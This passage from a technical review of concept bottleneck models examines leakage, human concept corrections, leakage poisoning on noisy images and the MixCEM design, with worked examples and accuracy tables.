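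With L_int, entering the true values of all 50 concepts lowered the average loss by only 0.0019, equivalent to raising the probability of the correct species from 0.500 to 0.501. On average, the corrections no longer did harm, but they barely helped. In the experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and by Marcou and colleagues, corrections helped models trained with L_int on incomplete versions of CUB a great deal. The annotations may explain much of the difference, because those studies used the shared species lists, whereas the values for individual photographs used here are noisy and reveal less about the species. The weight on L_int was also lower here than in Espinosa Zarlenga's main experiments.

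### Incomplete concepts and unrealistic corrections

Verghese and colleagues measured how incomplete each set of bird concepts was by training a linear classifier to predict the species from the 50 true values. They divided its log loss by that of a classifier that uses only how common each species is. The ratio ranged from 0.60 for the most informative sets to 0.86 for the least. Part of the remaining uncertainty must come from noise in the annotations, which adding more concepts might not remove.

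Harm rose with incompleteness in both studies, though the sizes of the associations differed.

| Change in the outcome, in standard deviations | Synthetic data: more weight on unknown concepts | CUB: less informative concept set |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint harm | +0.37 | +0.13 |
| Share of harmful orders | +0.24 | +0.19 |
| Largest partial harm | no clear change | +0.08 |

Each figure is for an increase of one standard deviation in incompleteness, and the effects are modest. The paper calls the link on CUB strong, but the small p-values mean only that the link is unlikely to be due to chance.

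Greater leakage is one explanation for the link. When the concepts leave more out, the head must rely more on the residual path, so a correction can do more damage by upsetting the match between the concepts and that path. But incompleteness also reduces the benefit of a correction. In the synthetic data, raising ω makes the known concepts less important to the label, so their true values contribute less new information. Since harm is the damage from a correction minus its benefit, this smaller benefit would increase harm even if the damage stayed the same. Neither study separates the two effects.

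Verghese and colleagues point out that training and testing on random orders may not match real use. With 50 concepts, only 6% of the steps that L_mono samples are among the first three corrections, yet users in the dermatology and blackjack studies made nearly all their corrections there. People also don't choose concepts at random, and might start with an obvious mistake or the concept that matters most for the diagnosis. The researchers suggest studying harm under such strategies and sampling steps in a way that covers the important combinations of corrections better than uniform sampling does.

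Some partially corrected states may also be implausible, as when an oracle corrects "red wings" but leaves "black wings" at its wrong predicted value. Such states can do harm even when the concept set is complete and nothing leaks, but correcting related concepts together would often avoid them.

The value a person enters for an unclear concept can matter even more. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* tested corrections on CUB photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly. The corrections should have had no effect, but as their number grew, task error rose to more than seven times its starting level. The cause was the common practice of entering 0 whenever an annotator was unsure about a concept. If someone cannot see a bird's belly, leaving the belly concepts at their predicted values is safer than marking them all absent.

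## Corrections on inputs unlike the training data

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that some leaky models stay wrong on inputs unlike their training data even after an oracle has corrected every concept, a failure they call leakage poisoning. Corrections should be especially useful on such inputs, because a person can still recognize concepts that the model gets wrong. For example, a radiologist may be able to read a noisy x-ray for which the concept encoder predicts the wrong concepts.

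On ordinary inputs, a correction can fail because it erases leaked information that the head needs. In leakage poisoning, an unusual input distorts the leaked information, and the head still relies on this distorted information after the correction because the correction doesn't remove it.

Suppose a model has one concept, "retractable claws", and one residual unit *z*. In the training photographs, *z* is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the head computes

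P(cat) = σ(6 × (claws − 0.5) + 2*z*).

Noise in a photograph of a dog makes the encoder output 0.6 for claws and 3 for *z*, a value the head never received in training. The model predicts "cat", so a person sets claws to 0.

| Photograph of a dog, claws set to 0 | Head's score | P(cat) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, *z* = −1 | −3 − 2 = −5 | 0.01 |
| Noisy, *z* = 3 | −3 + 6 = 3 | 0.95 |
| Noisy, head that reads only claws | −3 | 0.05 |

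The true value of "claws" is enough to identify the animal, so the concept list is sufficient. The correction fails because the distorted *z* outweighs the corrected value.

### Strict and leaky models on noisy images

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained eight kinds of concept model on normal images and tested them on normal and noisy ones. The noise changed up to 10% of an image's colour values to their maximum or minimum. An oracle corrected concepts in random order, by group if the dataset grouped them.

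The researchers' main strict model was an ordinary soft model with joint training. Its concept values can leak too, but a correction overwrites those values. The table shows task accuracy on the incomplete versions of CUB and AwA2, before any corrections and after all of them. MixCEM is the researchers' own design.

| Model | CUB, normal | CUB, noisy | AwA2, normal | AwA2, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
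| Joint soft model | 56.5% → 79.6% | 5.4% → 79.6% | 76.3% → 69.6% | 15.4% → 69.6% |
| Hybrid model | 72.1% → 87.5% | 4.8% → 24.3% | 89.4% → 92.4% | 18.1% → 28.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 74.4% → 92.1% | 6.8% → 44.6% | 90.1% → 96.7% | 17.4% → 35.5% |
| The same, trained on sequences of corrections | 72.6% → 96.1% | 8.0% → 78.0% | 88.7% → 96.8% | 20.0% → 42.1% |
| MixCEM | 74.6% → 96.6% | 11.6% → 90.4% | 88.7% → 98.5% | 16.7% → 83.7% |

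The soft model's results on AwA2 show that erasing leaked information can hurt or help accuracy. Corrections lowered accuracy by about 7 points on normal images and raised it by 54 points on noisy ones. The final accuracy was the same in both cases because, after a full correction, the head receives only the true concepts, regardless of the image.

With every concept corrected, the concept embedding model was 27 percentage points more accurate than the soft model on normal AwA2 images but 34 points less accurate on noisy ones. Its own accuracy fell from 96.7% to 35.5%. Both tests used the same true concept values, so the drop must have come from the part of the model's vectors that still depended on the image.

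A complete concept list does not always prevent the problem. With all 85 AwA2 concepts corrected on noisy images, the soft model reached 99.5% accuracy and the hybrid model 99.3%, but the concept embedding model reached only 44.8%. It did recover on the full CUB list, reaching 96.1%.

The amount of leakage does not predict the damage either. Concept embedding models trained on sequences of corrections leaked more than ordinary ones in earlier tests, but they recovered far better on noisy CUB images. How the head learns to use the leaked information also seems to matter.

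These figures come from correcting every concept, which real users rarely do. With 40% of the concept groups (two or three of the seven) corrected on noisy CUB images, accuracy was 23.4% for the soft model, 17.5% for the concept embedding model and 40.7% for MixCEM.

### How MixCEM decides when to use leaked information

MixCEM, short for Mixture of Concept Embeddings Model, reduces the influence of leaked information when it is unsure about a concept. The design builds on the researchers' observation that concept predictions were much less certain on noisy images. For each concept, the model works as follows:

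1. It stores two fixed vectors, *c̄*⁺ for "present" and *c̄*⁻ for "absent", which are the same for every image.
2. It computes two residual vectors from the image, *r*⁺ and *r*⁻, which can carry leaked information.
3. It adds each residual vector to its fixed vector and uses the results to estimate the probability *p* that the concept is present.
4. It measures its uncertainty as the entropy H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). This is 0 when *p* is 0 or 1, and 1 when *p* is 0.5.
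5. It multiplies the residual vectors by 1 − H(*p*) before adding them to the fixed ones, so *c*⁺ = *c̄*⁺ + (1 − H(*p*)) *r*⁺, and likewise for *c*⁻.
6. Like other concept embedding models, it mixes *c*⁺ and *c*⁻ in proportion to *p* and passes the result to the head.

A correction replaces *p* with 1 or 0 in the last step only. If it also changed *p* in step 4, the entropy would drop to 0 and all the leaked information would pass through.

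In the dog example, the encoder gave claws a probability of 0.6, so the same rule would multiply the influence of *z* by 0.03. After the correction, the score would be −3 + 0.17 = −2.83, and P(cat) would be 0.06. But if the noise had made the encoder wrongly give claws a probability of 0.99, the multiplier would be 0.92, and P(cat) would be 0.93 even after the correction. The rule therefore protects against unusual inputs only when they lead the encoder to make an uncertain prediction.

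Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use Platt scaling, which rescales the probabilities after training, using held-out data, so that they better reflect uncertainty. This helped on noisy images from both incomplete datasets. However, the held-out images are normal, so the rescaled probabilities can still be overconfident on unusual images.

Training also prepares the head to work without leaked information by randomly removing residual vectors and including the loss on the fixed vectors described earlier. Giving this loss little weight made corrections less effective on both normal and noisy images. The researchers varied several such settings but did not isolate the uncertainty rule, so it is unclear how much of MixCEM's advantage comes from that rule.

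### What MixCEM gains and costs

After full correction, MixCEM was the most accurate model in the table on both normal and noisy images, but noise still lowered its accuracy by 6 points on incomplete CUB and 15 points on incomplete AwA2.

The researchers also set a minimum standard for accuracy after a correction. A model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that uses only the corrected concepts, which they estimated with a small network. On noisy images, MixCEM generally met the standard on CUB and AwA2. It fell short on CIFAR-10 throughout the corrections, and on CelebA when 40%, 60% and 80% of the concepts were corrected. The researchers attribute this to unreliable concept labels in those two datasets.

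They also argue that MixCEM still benefits from leaked information on noisy images, because it can exceed this standard after a full correction. The CelebA result does not support this. MixCEM reached 62.5%, above the estimated standard of 54.8%, but a probabilistic model whose corrected vectors are the same for every image reached 63.0%, so the estimate was too low. The evidence is stronger on the incomplete versions of CUB and AwA2, where MixCEM beat both the standard and the probabilistic model.

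The advantage extended to other changes in the input. On images shrunk to a quarter of their size, MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than the concept embedding models once every concept was corrected. In another test, models were trained to judge the sum of 11 handwritten digits, with concept labels for only five of them, and then tested on photographs of house numbers. With those five concepts corrected, MixCEM's AUC for the task label was about 31 points above the ordinary concept embedding model's, but only 3 points above the probabilistic model's.

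TravelingBirds, a version of CUB by Koh and colleagues, tests whether models use the background as a shortcut. Each species appears against one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. When the concept list was incomplete and every concept was corrected, MixCEM was more than 10 points more accurate than the model trained on sequences of corrections. But with the complete list and no corrections, the soft, hybrid and probabilistic models all did better than MixCEM on the new backgrounds. The researchers suggest that fixed concept representations stop a model from using the background, but this doesn't explain the hybrid model's result, because its residual path can carry information about the background.

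MixCEM's drawbacks were modest. On normal images, before any corrections, it was at most about 2 points less accurate than the best concept model on each dataset, and its concept predictions were usually slightly worse. On full CUB, a pass through the training data took 50 seconds, compared with 30 for a concept embedding model, and each prediction took about 4% longer. MixCEM also has more parameters and more settings to tune. It helps less when an image is so degraded that the expert cannot identify the concepts either, and so cannot correct them.

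### Other designs and tests

De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *V-CEM*, also found that on noisy inputs, corrections kept working in ordinary bottleneck models but did little in concept embedding models. To fix this, they train each concept's vector to stay close to one of two fixed vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction then replaces the concept's vector with the fixed one, which removes everything the image contributed to it. On normal CelebA images, before any corrections, their model matched the concept embedding model's accuracy of 64.5%, while a bottleneck model with a linear head reached 49.8%. On noisy inputs, their model responded to corrections about as well as ordinary bottleneck models did.

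That safety has a drawback when the concept list is incomplete. Once a person has corrected every concept, the head receives only fixed vectors, so it can't use leaked information even on images like the training data. MixCEM keeps some of that information but risks passing distorted values to the head.

In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) limit the image's influence by using it to select from a small set of formulas, each of which calculates the label from the concepts alone. They tested corrections on inputs mixed with 10% random noise. In a task with pictures of a pendulum, the model learned a formula close to 8 × sin(angle) + 10, and its error fell to about zero as the oracle supplied the true concepts. Noise could still make such a model select the wrong formula after a correction, but could not change the formulas.

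*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about using uncertainty as a warning sign. The study tested three concept models built on CLIP on images damaged in ten ways, including noise, fog and missing pixels. At the highest severity, the top-ranked concept changed in 82% to 91% of ImageNet photographs, depending on the model. In one model, the entropy of the concept values changed by less than 0.001, so a monitor based on that entropy would have missed the damage. MixCEM's rule may have a similar weakness, but this result doesn't test it, because MixCEM uses a separate entropy for each concept, while the entropy here measures how activation is spread across all the concepts.

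Zhang and colleagues studied predictions without corrections, but their results suggest a practical limit on correcting concepts by hand. Two of their ImageNet models had 4,589 concepts each, too many for a person to correct one at a time if damage to the image reorders most of them.

### What this means for the two views

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work on leakage poisoning, later defended leakage but accepted that it can severely weaken corrections when inputs shift. The defence sets shortcuts aside as a general fault of neural networks.

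The noise experiments support only part of this reply. Before corrections, noise left every model in the table, strict or leaky, with less than 12% accuracy on CUB, which is a general weakness. After full correction, the strict model matched its accuracy on normal images, but the leaky models did not. Their failure to recover is specific to concept models, because it depends on what a correction leaves unchanged. It also does not require a shortcut, since leaked information that is valid on normal images can become misleading when noise distorts it.

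Corrections can fail even on ordinary images because the head relies on how concepts and residual units vary together. Verghese and colleagues suggest that this reliance is itself a kind of shortcut, which would be another reason not to separate the two problems completely.

For critics such as Parisini and colleagues, who see leakage as a problem in high-risk uses, these results are a reason to keep leaked information out of the head's input wherever unusual inputs are likely. If people corrected every concept, the strict soft model would be more accurate overall than the concept embedding model once noisy images made up more than about 26% of the incomplete CUB test, or 44% of the AwA2 test. Without corrections, the concept embedding model was more accurate on both normal and noisy images. But MixCEM beat the soft model in all of these conditions, so the results count more against leakage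 that survives a correction unchecked than against leakage in general.

It is unclear whether L_int, the loss that the defence recommends, would prevent poisoning. Espinosa Zarlenga compares it to MixCEM's loss on the fixed vectors, but MixCEM's loss trains the head to predict the label without any leaked information. L_int leaves the residual information in place, so the head can learn to depend on it. The gains from L_int reported earlier came from ordinary test images.

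A decisive experiment would give leaky models the best general protection against unusual inputs, then test corrections on kinds of damage absent from training. Researchers could train hybrid models with L_int, with and without noisy training images and other standard robustness methods, and compare them with MixCEM and an independently trained strict model. All the models would share a concept list and encoder design, and an oracle would make the same corrections to each, including the first two or three that a real user might make.

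Because the researchers would create the damage themselves, they would have a clean copy of each image and could also test what causes any loss of accuracy. After correcting the concepts on a noisy image, they could replace its residual values with those from the clean copy, or with the average from training. If the clean values restored accuracy, distorted leakage would be the cause. If even the average did better than the noisy values, the model would do better to ignore the leaked information on that image. The defender's case would be much stronger if general robustness training removed these accuracy gaps on unfamiliar kinds of damage. If the gaps remained, critics would have good grounds to require that corrections block leaked information wherever inputs may differ from the training data.

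## Whether a gain from corrections shows that concepts are used as meant

A rising intervention curve is direct evidence that corrections improve a concept model's predictions. It is weak evidence that the displayed concepts account for the whole decision, because a correction can lead the model to the right answer through information that it never displays. The curve is therefore more useful to a radiologist who checks a few signs on each x-ray and needs each correction to improve the diagnosis than to a hospital that must justify a diagnosis to a patient.

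Suppose a concept embedding model has a single concept, "black wings", with one vector for "present" and one for "absent". Its photographs show crows, gulls, blackbirds and robins in equal numbers. Glare hides the colour of the wings but not the size of the bird. For a large bird, the encoder stores "crow" in the "present" vector and "gull" in the "absent" vector. For a small bird, it stores "blackbird" and "robin" respectively. The head outputs whichever species it receives.

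| Bird | Display after correction | Vector the head receives | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | Black wings: yes | "crow" | Crow |
| Blackbird | Black wings: yes | "blackbird" | Blackbird |
| Gull | Black wings: no | "gull" | Gull |
| Robin | Black wings: no | "robin" | Robin |

Before any correction, the model guesses between two species, so it is right half the time. Once a person supplies the wing colour, it is always right. The gain is real because wing colour separates crows from gulls. But the display is identical for a crow and a blackbird, and it never shows the bird's size, which distinguishes them.

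### Information in the concept vectors

Parisini and colleagues argue that good results after corrections cannot rule out leakage. They call a model interpretable if a person can trace each output to the levels of meaningful concepts and nothing else. Their shortfall score can even favour a leaky model. In the bird example, a new head trained on the true concept would be right half the time, while the corrected model is always right, so the shortfall is 50 − 100 = −50 points. This is better than a leak-free model's score of zero, even though the corrected model leaks a full bit about the species.

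Even in ordinary soft and logit models, the shortfall is only a rough guide to leakage. Across models trained on CUB, its correlation with the leakage score was 0.72. On HAM10K, a set of skin lesion images with 18 concepts, the correlation was 0.49, so leakage accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall.

For concept embedding models, Parisini and colleagues say that the results of corrections do not show whether a model has leakage. The concept loss applies only to the displayed probabilities, while the head takes the vectors as input. Nothing in training limits what else the vectors contain, as long as the model can still predict the concept from them. This argument applies at any weight λ on the concept loss and any rate of simulated corrections, and the experiments tested low and high values of both.

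The researchers measured how much information each vector contains about the label, as a share of the label's total uncertainty, and averaged this over the concepts. Models with more label information in their vectors had higher task accuracy, but concept accuracy did not track either label information or task accuracy. Parisini and colleagues also cite the developers of these models, who had earlier reported that task accuracy on CUB stayed about the same with up to 90% of the concepts removed.

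This measure is cruder than their usual leakage score, which subtracts the information that the true concept carries. They could not subtract it here because estimates of information have different biases for long vectors and single values, so the result includes some information that a concept ought to carry. The comparison between models is more persuasive, because label information rose with task accuracy while concept accuracy did not.

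The vectors also contained more information about other concepts as λ and the rate of simulated corrections increased, while leakage in the displayed probabilities fell. Someone who checked only the display would conclude that the model was leaking less. Part of the increase may be harmless, though, because if two concepts are correlated, a vector that captures one better will also contain more information about the other.

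In an appendix on interventions, Parisini and colleagues describe two ways that these models can combine severe leakage with no shortfall. In the first, both vectors for a concept contain a lot of information about the label, as in the bird example. They call the second alignment leakage. For each input, one of the two vectors matches the concept's true state, and a correction always selects that one. A model trained with simulated corrections can learn to put more label information in the matching vector than in the other.

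They found alignment leakage on CUB and one synthetic dataset, mostly at high λ and high rates of simulated corrections, but not on the other two synthetic datasets or HAM10K. They cautiously suggest that something similar may explain why concept embedding models often respond well to corrections if they were trained with corrections, and only mildly if they were not.

However, a positive alignment score has two possible explanations, and the score does not distinguish between them. The encoder computes the vectors without access to the true concept, so it might simply put more label information in the vector for the answer it predicts. When that prediction is wrong, a correction would select the vector with less label information. Alternatively, the encoder might store in each vector its best prediction of the species given that answer. The prediction based on the true answer will usually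 be better, so the matching vector will again contain more information about the label. In that case, the correction helps because the concept is informative, as a user would hope.

Parisini and colleagues conclude that concept embedding models may be unsuitable for high-risk uses. Their evidence supports this for decisions that need a full explanation, but it doesn't show that corrections fail in these models. Their appendix contains cases where corrections work very well.

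### Comparing the weights of leaky and independent heads

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a well-trained leaky model can use its concepts much as an independent model does. The test used the hybrid model with 22 CUB concepts and 500 residual units, trained with L_int, the task loss after a full correction. Its head is linear, so each species has one weight for each of the 522 inputs. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga counted how many of the five inputs with the largest weights were also in the independent model's top five.

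| Heads compared | Average number shared, out of five |
|---|---|
| Two independent models with different random starts | 4.45 |
| Hybrid model with L_int and an independent model | 4.31 |
| Hybrid model without L_int and an independent model | 2.01 |

Choosing five of the 522 inputs at random would give an average overlap of 0.05. The difference between 4.45 and 4.31 was not statistically significant, and the pattern held with numbers of inputs other than five. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why people who call the independent model interpretable should not also call the hybrid interpretable.

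The comparison is good evidence that L_int changes how the head uses the named concepts. The model that barely responded to corrections shared about two of its top five inputs with the independent model, while the responsive one shared more than four. This helps explain why corrections work.

A list of the five largest weights is much weaker evidence that the concepts explain the decision, because it leaves out the other 517 weights. Suppose the top five weights all belong to concepts, each with a weight of 2 and a value that can change from 0 to 1. Together these concepts can move a species' score by 10. If 500 residual units each have a weight of 0.1 and all rise by 1, they move the score by 50, yet none of them appears in the top five. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of its input, so a residual unit with large values can have a large effect through a small weight.

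The hybrid's accuracy suggests that its residual units matter. Before any correction, it was about 26 points more accurate than the independent model, although the two predicted the concepts about equally well. Similar weights also do not guarantee that the concept values mean the same thing. The heads of two models can give "black wings" the same weight even if its value in one model also depends on the bird's size.

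### A network trained without a concept loss

Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments can support either side. It used an ordinary network with no concept loss, so nothing directly penalised a neuron for failing to match a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned one neuron in the second-to-last layer to each of the 22 CUB concepts and trained the network with L_int. Correcting those neurons then improved the network's task accuracy.

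The assigned neurons also predicted their concepts, with a mean ROC-AUC of 80.79%. This means that, given one random photograph with the concept and one without, a neuron gives the first a higher value about 81% of the time on average. The figures were about 94% for the hybrid and independent models, which did train on a concept loss.

Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a sign that L_int alone can tie a concept to a particular part of the network. It also shows that corrections can help when the uncorrected values are poor guides to the concepts. The neurons ranked about one in five pairs of photographs in the wrong order, and ROC-AUC measures only ranking. A neuron that output 0.02 for every bird with black wings and 0.01 for every other bird would have a ROC-AUC of 100%, but a person reading those values as probabilities would think that no bird had black wings.

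A model trained without a concept loss can still use concept labels in training. L_int puts the true concept values into the assigned neurons, so the head learns what a 0 or 1 in each position means from the same labels that an oracle later supplies. L_int therefore trains the head to respond to corrections. It is more surprising that the neurons' own values came to resemble the concepts.

Even that resemblance may come from the species label. Suppose L_int has given the "black wings" neuron a positive weight for crows. The ordinary task loss then rewards the network for raising that neuron whenever it recognises a crow, whether or not the wings are visible. In this version of CUB, all birds of a species share concept values, so a neuron that responds to black-winged species will predict the "black wings" labels well. Annotations of individual photographs, including some of birds that look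 unusual for their species, would help show whether the neuron detects the wings or the species.

Laguna and colleagues found that some ordinary networks respond to corrections without fine-tuning. On chest x-rays, the networks responded only after fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning did not change their internal representations. The improved response must therefore have come from a change in how the later layers used those representations.

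### Testing for a full explanation

Espinosa Zarlenga concedes that a user cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from the displayed concepts, but argues that no model can offer a full explanation when the concept set is incomplete. This argument confuses explaining the model's decision with explaining the correct answer. If a model with hard concepts and no residual path displays "black wings: yes" and predicts "crow", the display fully explains that decision, because the head received nothing else. The same model would label every blackbird a crow, so the incomplete concept set limits its accuracy, but a person can still fully trace its decisions.

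The argument is stronger as a claim about usefulness. Espinosa Zarlenga holds that a partial explanation from an accurate model is worth more than one from a much less accurate model. That may be true for many users, but they would need to know how partial the explanation is.

An intervention curve can give a minimum for the share of a model's decisions that the displayed concepts cannot explain. On the incomplete CUB set, Parisini and colleagues trained a head on the true values of the 22 concepts that reached 83.6% accuracy. Marcou and colleagues' linear head reached 84.9%. In the leakage-poisoning experiments, a concept embedding model reached 92.1% on normal photographs with all 22 concepts corrected. If 84.9% is close to the best accuracy the concepts allow, a rule based on them alone could match the model's decisions on at most about 93% of the photographs. A curve that rises this high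 is good for someone making corrections, but it is also evidence that the displayed concepts do not fully explain the decisions.

A curve that ends below this limit does little to show whether the head uses the concepts as meant. Park's two tests are also limited. If the head uses the concepts as meant, supplying their true values should not lower accuracy, but the bird model passes this test easily. Shuffling the concept labels before training can reveal a route around the concepts, but training on meaningless concepts strongly pushes the model toward that route, so the result does not show how much a normally trained model depends on it.

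Low leakage scores can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores for four kinds of concept model. An energy-based model had almost no leakage about the label (0.0017), compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.0982 for a concept embedding model. The energy-based model scored low because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concept values did not explain its decisions.

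*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) addresses the second need more directly. It shows that training a model to use its concepts as much as possible is a weaker requirement than minimising its reliance on a side channel, the paper's term for a residual path. It proposes a Sidechannel Independence Score to measure that reliance. The distinction matters for L_int, which rewards a head for using true concept values but doesn't penalise it for also using the residual units.

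Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, found that partial corrections can still do harm. A good endpoint therefore does not show that even the first need is met.

Researchers could test directly whether the displayed concepts explain a model's decisions by keeping those concepts fixed and changing everything else. They could take two inputs with the same true concepts, correct every concept, and then exchange the residual units or concept vectors between the inputs. If the displayed concepts fully explain the decisions, neither decision will change. In the bird model, exchanging the vectors of a crow and a blackbird would reverse both decisions. A hospital could repeat the test on many pairs and use the share of decisions that change to learn how often something outside the displayed concepts can alter a diagnosis.
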